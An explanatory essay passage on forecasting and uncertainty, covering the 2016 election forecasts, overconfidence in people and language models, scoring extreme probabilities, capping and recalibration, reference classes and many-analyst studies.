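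Allowing for error tends to pull extreme forecasts toward the middle, because almost any other probability is less extreme than one in a billion or 99.9 percent. The objection that doubt could just as well push an estimate the other way is correct for a forecast of 50 percent.

More evidence can move a forecast back toward 0 or 100 percent. Suppose the commuter finds a second argument for 99.9 percent, also 95 percent likely to be sound, and either argument is enough to support that figure. If their flaws are independent, both fail only 0.25 percent of the time, and the forecast rises to 99.8 percent. If both rely on the same records, a single mistake could make both fail. If the chance of both failing is 2.5 percent, the forecast is 98.9 percent.

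Some critics worry that if no argument can rule out disaster, the method forbids everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this worry under the name "Pascal's mugging" and replies that it has little relevance to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Some very small probabilities are also trustworthy. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery without correctly estimating probabilities below one in a million. A lottery, unlike a new collider, has a simple mechanism that people have tested many times.

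### The 2016 presidential election

Before the 2016 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won, forecasters with much the same polls gave Hillary Clinton very different chances of winning. FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's site, gave her 71 percent. The New York Times (2016) gave her 85 percent, and the political scientist Drew Linzer gave her 88 percent. HuffPost ran 10 million simulated elections and reported 98.0 percent. The neuroscientist Sam Wang gave her 98 to 99 percent on his site, the Princeton Election Consortium, until shortly before the vote.

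In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), Linzer explains that the best guess of every model based on polls was that Clinton would win the same states, for 323 of the 538 electoral votes. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance than other forecasters did because it trusted the polls less.

Each poll reaches only a sample of voters, and the errors from sampling mostly cancel when a forecaster averages many polls. But if Trump's supporters are less willing to answer pollsters, every poll will be off in the same direction, and averaging won't remove that error. A forecaster has to assume how large this shared error could be.

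The assumption matters because Trump needed several states at once. *Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, reports that FiveThirtyEight's polls-only forecast gave him a 21.1 percent chance in Michigan, 23.0 percent in Pennsylvania and 16.5 percent in Wisconsin. If the three results were independent, his chance of winning all of them would be 0.8 percent, the product of the three figures. If they were as closely linked as possible, he would win the other two whenever he won Wisconsin, so his chance would be 16.5 percent, about 20 times as high.

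Volkening, Linder and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, ran 10,000 simulated elections with separate errors in each state, and Trump won about 5 percent of them. When they made errors similar in states with similar populations, he won about 21 percent. An earlier version of their program mixed up which state was which, and it gave similar results. Volkening and colleagues conclude that whether the errors were linked mattered more than exactly how they were linked.

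Wang's method shows how a single number, the likely size of the error shared by the polls, affects a forecast. He combined the state polls into one national margin, the amount by which all of them would have to move to produce a tie. Two days before the vote, the margin was 2.6 points for Clinton. Wang (2016) explains in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* that he needed only the likely error to turn this margin into a probability. The first two rows below are his figures, and the other two apply his formula to larger errors.

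| Assumed shared error | Clinton's chance with a 2.6-point margin |
|---|---|
| Under 1 point | 98–99% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 2 points | 86% |
| 4 points | 72% |

The last row nearly matches FiveThirtyEight's forecast. That December, Wang wrote in a post for the Princeton Election Consortium (2016) that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty had corresponded to about four points and his own to less than one. In *Final Projections 2016*, he reports that on the morning of the election he used the 1.1-point error and a final margin of 2.2 points to get 93 percent.

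Some evidence supported the low figure. Wang found that his margin had missed by only 0.6 points on average over the previous six presidential elections. Linzer pointed out before the vote that in 2012 the polls had overestimated Obama in 22 states even though they underestimated him on average, which suggested that state errors didn't move together much. But six elections are a small sample for judging how large a rare error can be. Wang also thought that following the margin over time would reveal errors shared among the states. It could reveal shared movements in the polls, but not an error that stayed the same all year.

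Trump beat Linzer's polling averages by five points per state on average. In *Looking ahead* (2016), written as the results came in, Wang said he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five. He explained on the Princeton Election Consortium site that he raised the minimum to two points for 2020 by changing one line of code.

More polls can't reveal an error that all the polls share. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, tested how assumptions about such an error affect a forecast, using a model developed for *The Economist*. The model assumes that the shared error is equally likely to favour either party. They gave it the 2016 polls up to two weeks before the vote and changed that assumption so that the polls leaned toward one side by about one point of vote share. This shifted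 the forecast by many electoral votes, and they conclude that a headline such as "80%+ chance" depends heavily on the assumption.

The links between states are just as hard to measure. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, and the country holds a presidential election only every four years. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) describes how the team behind *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast had to make up for the limited data with strong assumptions. The team also found some errors only after publishing the forecast, and had to restart the model and explain the changes publicly.

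A single election gives some evidence about the forecasts. Trump's victory was 29 times as probable under a forecast that gave him a 29 percent chance as under one that gave him 1 percent, but only about twice as probable as under the Times's 15 percent. The result is strong evidence against the most confident forecasts but weak evidence for choosing between the others. Research teams that analyse the same dataset also reach different results because they make different choices in their analysis.

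A reader in 2016 could have used the formula without building a model. Someone who thought Wang's assumption about shared error had an 80 percent chance of being adequate, and who would have given Clinton a 70 percent chance if it was not, should have put her chance at 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or about 93 percent. Clinton would still have been the clear favourite, but Trump's chance would have been almost seven times the 1 percent implied by Wang's model.

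*Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) argues that forecasters should have included this kind of doubt in their published figures. Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) favors dropping election probabilities or, failing that, publishing them with the figures that a two- or four-point polling error would produce. It compares two hypothetical models of a state like Michigan, where Clinton led by about 3.5 points. A four-point error against her lowers her chance of winning from 70 to 47 percent in the cautious model and from 99 to 37 percent in the confident one. Publishing these alternatives seems better than publishing no probability, because they show readers which assumption the forecast depends on.

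### Small causes and future discoveries

Some things are inherently hard to predict, even with a sound model. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded one number from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one at first, then diverged until the two looked unrelated.

In systems like this, small errors grow by multiplication. Suppose an error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. An error a thousandth of the size that would ruin the forecast reaches that size after about ten doublings, or 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only another 20 days. Forecasters therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points. If it rains in 30 of 100 runs, they can give a 30 percent chance of rain. Far enough ahead, they learn no more from the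 runs than from the base rate for that time of year.

Small causes can also decide human events. Fewer than 80,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the 2016 US presidential election, out of more than 130 million nationwide. Nobody could have traced every conversation or late news story that changed a vote. This is a reason to keep the probability away from 100 percent in a close race, but not to expect an upset when one side is 30 points ahead.

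The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no one can predict the future course of history scientifically. The growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, he reasoned, and no one can use scientific methods to predict what people will only discover later, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it.

His argument rules out knowing a discovery's content in advance, but not estimating the chance that someone will make it. A person can estimate a 20 percent chance of a cure for a disease within ten years without knowing how the cure would work. If researchers solved 6 of 60 comparable problems in the last decade, 10 percent is a sensible starting point for the chance that they will solve another one in the next. The base rate can change, as the recent surprises from AI in mathematics show, so an argument that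 relies on it can also be unsound.

Popper's point also matters for forecasts that don't mention discoveries. Suppose an engineer gives today's leading type of battery a 90 percent chance of still leading in 2040 if nobody finds something much better, and 20 percent if somebody does. The engineer doesn't need to know what the discovery would be to allow for it. If there is a 25 percent chance of such a discovery, the forecast should be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 72.5 percent.

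### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can affect the outcome. Wang described his work in 2016 as "math for activism". He told readers that the presidential race was basically settled and that they would do more good working on races for Congress. A commenter on his site later suggested that his 99 percent forecast had made Clinton's supporters complacent. That is only one reader's opinion, but the effect is possible, and it seems to create a paradox. If people react to every forecast, perhaps no published forecast can be right.

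Two papers from 1954 showed that this doesn't follow. Herbert Simon wrote about elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote mainly about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. All three argue that if a forecaster knows how people will react to a forecast, and that reaction varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after people have reacted to it.

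Suppose a candidate would get 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but she loses 0.4 points to complacency for every point above 50 that a published forecast gives her. If the forecaster publishes 55, she loses 2 points and gets 53, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 53.6, she loses about 1.4 points and gets 53.6.

The general proof uses a fixed-point theorem. A graph can show the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. A forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal, where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0 the curve can't be below the diagonal, and at 100 it can't be above it, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere.

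If the curve has a jump, it can miss the diagonal. Suppose the candidate gets 45 percent after any forecast above 50, because her supporters stay at home, and 55 percent after any other. Then no published forecast of her vote share can be right. Real electorates are less likely to behave like this, because people react at different points, so the total changes gradually. A bigger practical problem is that forecasters rarely know how people will react. Simon's result shows that a correct public forecast exists, but finding it requires good evidence about how forecasts affect people.

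There can also be more than one correct forecast. If depositors believe a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing, they leave their money in it and it probably survives. If they believe the chance is 95 percent, they rush to withdraw and it probably fails. Either figure could be accurate once published, so evidence about the bank's finances can't determine which one to give. A forecaster in this position should say whether the figure assumes that depositors will see it.

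## Choosing how extreme a figure to state

After allowing for mistakes, a forecaster may still have to choose between 95, 99 and 99.9 percent, which mean being wrong once in 20, once in 100 and once in 1,000 forecasts. Feeling certain is a poor guide to which figure is right.

### How often people are wrong when they feel sure

In *Knowing with certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and asked how likely their answers were to be right. When people said 100 percent, they were right about 70 to 85 percent of the time.

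That scale stopped at 100 percent, so the next experiment let people state odds as high as they liked. They chose which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they had chosen correctly. When they gave odds of 100:1, which implies being right 99 percent of the time, they were right 73 percent of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000:1 and 1,000,000:1, they were wrong on 10 to 15 percent of the questions. Accuracy rose with the stated odds, but multiplying the odds by a hundred or more only cut the errors roughly in half.

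In case people didn't understand odds, the researchers gave another group a 20-minute lecture on them and a chart for converting them to probabilities. When members of this group said 1,000:1, their accuracy justified only about 5:1.

People also believed their figures enough to bet on them, but their willingness to bet did not mean the figures were accurate. The researchers proposed a bet on every answer to which a person had given odds of at least 50:1, with terms that favoured anyone whose odds were accurate. Of 42 people, 39 were willing to play. In a final experiment with real bets, 13 of 19 people agreed to play. They were wrong on 12 percent of these answers, about six times as often as odds of 50:1 imply. The researchers waived the losses.

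The exact error rates don't carry over to other questions, because people tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones. Overconfidence also depends on practice. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters, who all get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the finding that when weather forecasters give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. But a good record at 70 percent doesn't show that someone can distinguish a 99 percent chance from a 99.9 percent chance.

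### The confidence that language models state

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones. One task was to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age. When the guess had to be within a year, the models stated 34 percent confidence, but the chance of being right was about 10 percent according to life tables.

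*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of newer models, found that they routinely stated 90 to 100 percent confidence and were right far less often. In one part of the test, models from six labs stated at least about 80 percent confidence in 120 of 167 wrong answers. This is the share of wrong answers that were confident, but a person deciding whether to trust a confident answer needs to know how often confident answers are wrong. For example, a model that stated 90 percent confidence in every answer and was right 90 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, even though all its wrong answers would be confident.

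Results on future events are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market. The confidence of the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, was off by 12 percentage points on average, and it was the only model that did better than a forecaster who gave every question the base rate of 40 percent. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in seven models' average forecasts of football matches, but football is a weak test of extreme figures because few matches are close to certain the day before. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models got better Brier scores than the human tester, but newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

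The largest gap comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and to forecast its success on each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 61.7 percent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled nine. Settling nine open conjectures is a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were very poorly calibrated. The model gave only one problem a chance as high as 90 percent, and it failed to solve that problem.

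The forecasts still contained useful information. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71 percent of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use these forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the attempt would succeed. The way the model chose the problems probably widened the gap between its forecasts and its results, because a list of problems that look more than 50 percent likely to be solvable will include many whose difficulty the model has underestimated.

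### What an extra nine is worth

The log score puts a price on the choice between 99 and 99.9 percent. If the event happens, the higher figure gains ln(0.999) − ln(0.99), or 0.009. If it doesn't, the higher figure loses ln(0.01) − ln(0.001), or 2.3. When the chance of error is e, the move pays on average only if

**0.009 × (1 − e) > 2.3 × e**

which requires e to be below about 0.39 percent, or one error in 255 forecasts. The same calculation works for other steps:

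| Change in forecast | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Pays if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 99% | 0.041 | 1.6 | 2.5% |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.009 | 2.3 | 0.39% |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.0009 | 2.3 | 0.039% |

Under the Brier score, moving a forecast from 99 to 99.9 percent improves the expected score if the actual chance of error is below 0.55 percent, which is halfway between the two stated chances of error, 1 percent and 0.1 percent.

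A forecaster who doesn't know the chance of error should use its average. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that forecasts like this one fail once in 1,000 times, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they fail once in 20. The average chance of error is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59 percent. A forecast doesn't have to be a round number, so the best one here is 99.4 percent, even though such forecasts probably succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

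In a tournament, one extreme forecast that proves wrong can outweigh small gains on many questions. Metaculus compares two forecasters on a question by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome, then multiplying by 100. On that scale, a forecaster who says 99.9% when a rival says 99% gains 0.9 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten leading bots (AI programs that forecast without human help) by an average of 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. That is about 124 points in total, little more than half the 230 points lost on one such miss.

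### How long a record justifies 99.9 percent

A forecaster could try to use past forecasts to justify a figure of 99.9 percent. If each forecast has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of no misses in n independent forecasts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. After n forecasts without a miss, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

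It takes about 300 forecasts without a miss to show an error rate below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to show one below 1 in 1,000. At one forecast a day, 3,000 would take more than eight years. A single miss raises the 3,000 to about 4,700.

A short record provides very little evidence about whether a forecaster is right 99 percent or 99.9 percent of the time. Someone who is wrong 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of making 100 forecasts without an error, so a perfect record of 100 is weak evidence for the higher figure.

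The rule sets a standard for proof, which is stricter than the standard for a best estimate. Laplace's rule of succession already gives 99.9 percent after 998 successes in a row. A forecaster may also have good reasons for an extreme figure before making any forecasts. For example, a commuter can use 10,000 past departures as evidence about tomorrow's train.

The forecasts also have to be similar and independent. Saying every day for eight years that a certain government won't fall this week produces about 3,000 forecasts, but they mostly test one judgement about one country. Similar forecasts are hard to find for unusual questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two AI forecasting systems put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, at 1 and 2.2 percent. The article's author, whose movement has put its money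 and energy into such a treaty, found the low figures alarming but suspected that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. A long record of forecasting elections and company results can't show whether 1 or 2.2 percent is the better estimate for such a treaty.

### Capping forecasts

One way to avoid disastrous misses is to cap forecasts, for example by never going above 99 percent or below 1 percent. In a 2026 synthesis of its research on bots, Metaculus reports that 38 percent of the prize winners in its autumn 2025 tournament did this. Among winners, capping correlated with score more strongly than any other practice did, with a correlation of 0.48.

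The proposed reason is that a bot's near-certainty can come from a blunder, such as misreading the question, inventing a fact or relying on old news. One such mistake at very high confidence can lose more points than a season of correct extreme forecasts gains. Metaculus mentions bots that treated an open question as already settled and submitted near-certain forecasts. In its collection of advice from bot makers, one maker reports losing 90 points because nobody had told the bot to assume that the event hadn't happened yet.

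Suppose a bot's 99.9 percent forecasts are right 99.9 percent of the time when it reads the question correctly, but it misreads one question in 200 and gets those wrong. Its chance of error is about 0.6 percent, which is above the 0.39 percent threshold, so capping its forecasts at 99 percent improves its average score. If its maker adds a check that reduces misreadings to one in 2,000, the chance of error falls to about 0.15 percent and the cap makes the score worse.

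The evidence that capping helps is thin. Only 39 bot makers answered the autumn survey, and the correlation depends on about a dozen winners who capped. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, the correlation across 41 bots was −0.03, which is essentially zero. The autumn comparison was only among winners, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the spring result doesn't support capping as a general rule. None of the 33 bot features tested in the spring survey had a statistically significant link to performance after a correction for the number of tests. Prize winners had to answer and others didn't, so neither survey is a fair sample. A correlation also can't show that the cap caused the better scores, because makers who think to add one may be more careful in other ways.

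### The cost of too much caution

Capping forecasts at 99 percent protects against overconfidence and lowers the average score only slightly, whereas a cap at 90 percent lowers it much more. The table gives the average log score that a forecaster loses per question by stating the wrong figure.

| How often the events happen | Stating 90% | Stating 99% | Stating 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.144 | 0.367 |
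| 99% | 0.071 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 99.9% | 0.100 | 0.007 | 0 |

For events that happen 99 percent of the time, stating 90 percent adds five times as much to the average penalty as stating 99.9 percent, and a hundred times as much under the Brier score. Overconfident forecasters do worst when events are much less certain than they seem, as in the first row. The 1977 experiments suggest that people who get no feedback often overestimate certainty in this way.

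Someone with a record of past forecasts can correct either fault by recalibrating. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a straight line to the log-odds:

**new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds**

When a is zero, a value of b above 1 moves forecasts away from 50 percent, which forecasters call extremizing, and a value below 1 moves them toward it. If b is 1.5, a forecast of 80 percent (odds of 4:1) becomes 89 percent (8:1). If b is 0.5, a forecast of 99 percent (99:1) becomes 91 percent (about 10:1).

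Metaculus's synthesis reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In a separate test on 177 past questions, Platt scaling improved one system's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, although an informal check found that this system's results didn't hold up on different questions. These gains show that the original forecasts had a correctable bias, but they don't show whether the forecasts were too cautious or too bold.

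Extremizing is riskier without a good record to fit it to. In the spring survey, bots that extremized tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30), though this could be chance. Several bot makers tried it and gave it up. One fell from 20th place to about 63rd after adding it along with several other changes, so it is unclear how much of the drop extremizing caused.

Even a well-fitted line can be wrong at the ends. With b at 1.5, a forecast of 99 percent becomes 99.9 percent, which implies an error rate of about one in a thousand. If most of the past forecasts were between 20 and 80 percent, they provide almost no evidence about errors that rare. It makes sense to recalibrate forecasts in the middle of the range and to be more cautious about recalibrated figures above 99 percent.

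Forecasters can state some tiny probabilities without such restraint because they can calculate them directly. In a lottery where players choose 6 numbers out of 49, each ticket has one of 13,983,816 possible combinations. Counting the combinations gives the chance of winning the jackpot, without the record of 42 million losing tickets that the rule of three would require. A forecaster who refused to go below 1 in 1,000 would value a ticket for a $10 million jackpot at $10,000, when it is worth about 72 cents. If every combination were sold once, the same forecaster would expect about 14,000 tickets to win the jackpot, although only one could.

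### How each fault shows in a record

Overconfidence shows up as too many misses among the most extreme forecasts. A person who has given 99 percent to 200 independent events should expect about two misses. Eight or more would occur only about once in 1,000 times if the 99 percent were right. Under the log score, an overconfident forecaster typically has many tiny gains and a few large losses. For someone who states 99.9 percent instead of 99, one miss cancels the extra gain from about 254 correct forecasts.

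An overly cautious forecaster has too few misses. Out of 100 events given a 90 percent chance, about ten should fail to happen, and two or fewer would be surprising. Such a forecaster never has a terrible score but repeatedly scores a little worse than bolder people on easy questions. If the cause is a cap on how extreme their forecasts can be, many forecasts will be exactly at the cap, and nearly all of those will come true.

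Excessive caution at 90 percent is also much easier to detect than overconfidence at 99.9 percent. Fifty forecasts at 90 percent without a miss are strong evidence that the figure was too low, while someone who says 99.9 percent when 99 percent is justified can easily make 100 forecasts without a miss that would reveal the error. How a forecaster should respond to a miss depends on its cause. If they misread the question, a better check before submitting may fix the problem, and lowering all their other forecasts would only make those too cautious. If they understood the question and the event surprised them, their other forecasts at that level are probably too high as well.

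## How the same data leads to different estimates

Two well-calibrated forecasters can read the same report and give very different estimates. They may have started from different priors, or they may disagree about how strongly the report supports the claim. They may also have compared the case with different past cases or used different statistical models.

### Different priors and different likelihood ratios

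Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves one person's estimate from 10 to 31 percent and another's from 50 to 80 percent. Although they agree about the evidence, the gap between their estimates grows from 40 to 49 percentage points. But the second person's odds remain nine times the first person's, at 1:1 against 1:9 before the evidence and 4:1 against 4:9 after it.

Two people can agree about the evidence and still reach different estimates. Comparing how much each person's odds changed shows whether they agree. If both multiplied their odds by four, they read the evidence the same way, and their estimates differ only because they started with different odds.

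People who start with the same estimate can also end up with different ones if they interpret new evidence differently. Suppose Nadia and Tom both give a company a 40 percent chance of bringing a new battery to market, which is odds of 2:3. The company then announces that a breakthrough is coming. Nadia trusts the company and thinks such an announcement is three times as likely from a company that will succeed as from one that will fail, so her odds rise to 2:1, or 67 percent. Tom thinks companies make these announcements when progress stalls and they need money. He considers the announcement half as likely from a company that will succeed as from one that will fail, so his odds fall to 1:3, or 25 percent.

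Tom's reading is reasonable, but it commits him to treating silence as evidence that the company will succeed. Suppose he thinks 30 percent of companies that will succeed make such an announcement, compared with 60 percent of those that will fail. Then 70 percent of the successes stay silent and only 40 percent of the failures do, so if the company had stayed silent, he should have raised his estimate to about 54 percent. If he would have lowered it then too, he has made a mistake, because the announcement and its absence can't both make success less likely.

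Nadia and Tom could look up how often successful and unsuccessful companies made such announcements in the past. They would first have to agree on which companies are comparable.

### The reference-class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares a new case to. The firm that interviewed the job applicant makes offers to 10 percent of its interviewees. Suppose it makes offers to 20 percent of the engineers it interviews and 4 percent of the people who apply from abroad, and the applicant is an engineer from abroad. All three base rates are correct, but the highest is five times the lowest.

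The logician John Venn noticed this difficulty in the nineteenth century. Any person or event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequency. Hans Reichenbach, a later defender of the frequency view, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrow classes contain few cases. If the firm has interviewed only three engineers from abroad and made an offer to one of them, the 33 percent offer rate is based on too few cases to be reliable.

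A forecaster can combine a narrow class with a broad one. For example, she could count the firm's overall rate as 20 extra interviewees, two of whom got offers. Adding the three engineers from abroad, one of whom got an offer, gives 3 offers among 23 people, or 13 percent. Another forecaster might count the overall rate as only five extra interviewees, which gives 1.5 offers among 8 people, or 19 percent. The right weight depends on how much groups of applicants usually differ from one another, and a small firm's records may not show that.

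In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hajek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* that the problem affects every account of probability that offers guidance about what to believe, not only those that define probability as a frequency. People who define probability as personal expectation can avoid it by requiring only that estimates be consistent, but then their theory gives the applicant no reason to prefer an estimate of 10 percent to one of 90. Hajek's solution was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. "10 percent, given that she is an interviewee" and "20 percent, given that she is an engineer" can then both be true, though she still has to decide which one to act on.

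The usual mistake is to choose the reference class after seeing what rate it gives. An investor who likes the battery company might compare it with "hardware firms with experienced founders and a working prototype", and each added condition may raise the success rate by excluding a few failures. Calculating the rates for several plausible classes before choosing one makes this harder. If the rates run from 4 to 20 percent, two careful people's starting estimates could differ by roughly that much.

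### One poll, five results

People who agree on the data and the question can still reach different estimates because they use different statistical models. Forecasters of the 2016 presidential election disagreed about how to turn polls into a probability, but producing a single poll also requires judgement.

In September 2016, The Upshot (2016), a section of the New York Times, published a poll of 867 likely voters in Florida that showed Clinton ahead by one point. The Upshot also gave the raw responses to four respected pollsters and asked each to estimate the result. Gelman (2016), a statistician who took part, reports that one team had Trump ahead by one point, while the other estimates had Clinton ahead by one to four points. Sampling error can't explain this five-point spread, because everyone used responses from the same 867 people.

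Pollsters have to decide who is likely to vote and how much weight to give each respondent so that the sample resembles the electorate. The team that had Trump ahead knew each person's party registration because the names came from voter lists. It adjusted the sample for party registration, using Florida's 2012 voters and the changes it expected since then (Gelman, 2016).

A small difference in these weights can reverse the result. For example, suppose registered Democrats back Clinton 90 to 10, registered Republicans back Trump 90 to 10, and everyone else splits evenly. If Democrats make up 40 percent of the weighted sample and Republicans 36 percent, Clinton leads by 3.2 points. If the figures are 38 and 39 percent, Trump leads by 0.8.

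Trump won Florida by just over one point. That isn't strong evidence for adjusting by registration, since chance alone can move the lead in a poll of this size by about six points in either direction.

### Twenty-nine teams and a football dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Each team reported an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin divided by the odds for those with the lightest.

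The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Nine did not, and no team found a significant negative effect.

Those totals exaggerate the disagreement. Twenty-two of the 29 estimates were between 1.10 and 1.48, and the highest had a margin of error so wide (0.11 to 78.66) that it ruled out almost nothing. Two teams both estimated 1.28, but one called the effect significant (with a margin of 1.04 to 1.57) and the other did not (0.77 to 2.13), so their verdicts alone make them seem to contradict each other.

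The teams still adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position or height. A team leader discovered that adjusting for a player's club and league might explain why some teams found no significant effect. But the records listed each player's club when the data was collected, and a player might have been at a different club when the referee showed the card. The organizers asked the ten teams that had adjusted for these factors to rerun their analyses without them, and let each team decide which version to keep.

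The wording could also be interpreted in more than one way. Comparing raw rates shows whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, but judging whether referees treat them unfairly requires first allowing for differences such as playing position. Because these are different quantities, two teams could each estimate one correctly and get different numbers.

Expertise explained little of the difference between teams' estimates. Among the nine teams with the strongest statistical background, 78 percent found a significant effect, compared with 68 percent of the rest, and the estimates were about equally spread out in both groups. The median estimate was 1.31 for analyses that other teams rated highly and 1.28 for lower-rated ones. Team leaders' beliefs before seeing the data were only weakly correlated with their results (0.14, which could easily be chance). Their beliefs when they submitted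 their final reports were more strongly correlated with those results (0.43), so the leaders had apparently shifted their beliefs toward what they found.

The teams had all worked from the same data, but their leaders' beliefs moved closer together after the teams read reports on one another's methods and discussed them by email. On a scale from −2 to +2, the standard deviation of those beliefs fell from 1.20 to 0.70. By the end, 78 percent of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown.

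### Immigration and support for social policy

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) found a wider split in a larger experiment, reported in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. In the experiment, 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams had survey data from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, which removed the usual incentive to find something striking.

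The teams produced 1,253 statistical models. More than half of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero, about a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17 percent showed that it increased support. Because some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, there were 89 conclusions in all:

| Conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence goes against the hypothesis | 54 | 61% |
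| The evidence supports the hypothesis | 23 | 26% |
| The data can't test the hypothesis | 12 | 13% |

To explain the spread, Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 common decisions, such as which countries to include and how to measure support, and used them to predict the numerical results. These decisions explained 2.6 percent of the variation, and the researchers' expertise and attitudes explained at most another 1.2 percent, leaving about 95 percent unexplained. The share of a team's results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the differences between conclusions, so teams with similar results could still reach different conclusions.

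The 95 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams tested several hypotheses at once, with at least two measures of immigration and six kinds of policy. Immigration could affect support for pensions differently from support for unemployment benefits. Most of the estimates were also close to zero, which agrees with the earlier study the experiment was based on. The 95 percent also includes variation among the models of a single team, which researchers routinely report.

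Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seems suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. Engzell's objection about single teams doesn't remove the problem, because 82 percent of the variation between teams was still unexplained. But the experiment is better evidence that analysts disagree when a question is loosely worded than that they would disagree when it is precise.

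Analysts agree much more about some datasets. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes 38 analyses of the same brain recordings, made by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. On five of seven hypotheses about the whole group of subjects, at least 80 percent of the analyses agreed. But agreement didn't guarantee a correct answer. Most teams rejected some hypotheses the organizers had expected to be true.

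### AI agents as analysts

The red-card project took 20 months. AI agents can now repeat this kind of experiment thousands of times, and researchers can change one condition while holding the others fixed.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four language models to run 4,946 complete analyses of three datasets. These were the football data, data from a trial of AI coding tools by METR (an organization that evaluates AI models), and a long-running survey of American voters. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removed the ambiguity in the original football question. A separate AI auditor checked each run for invented results and other serious errors, and 3,303 runs (67 percent) passed.

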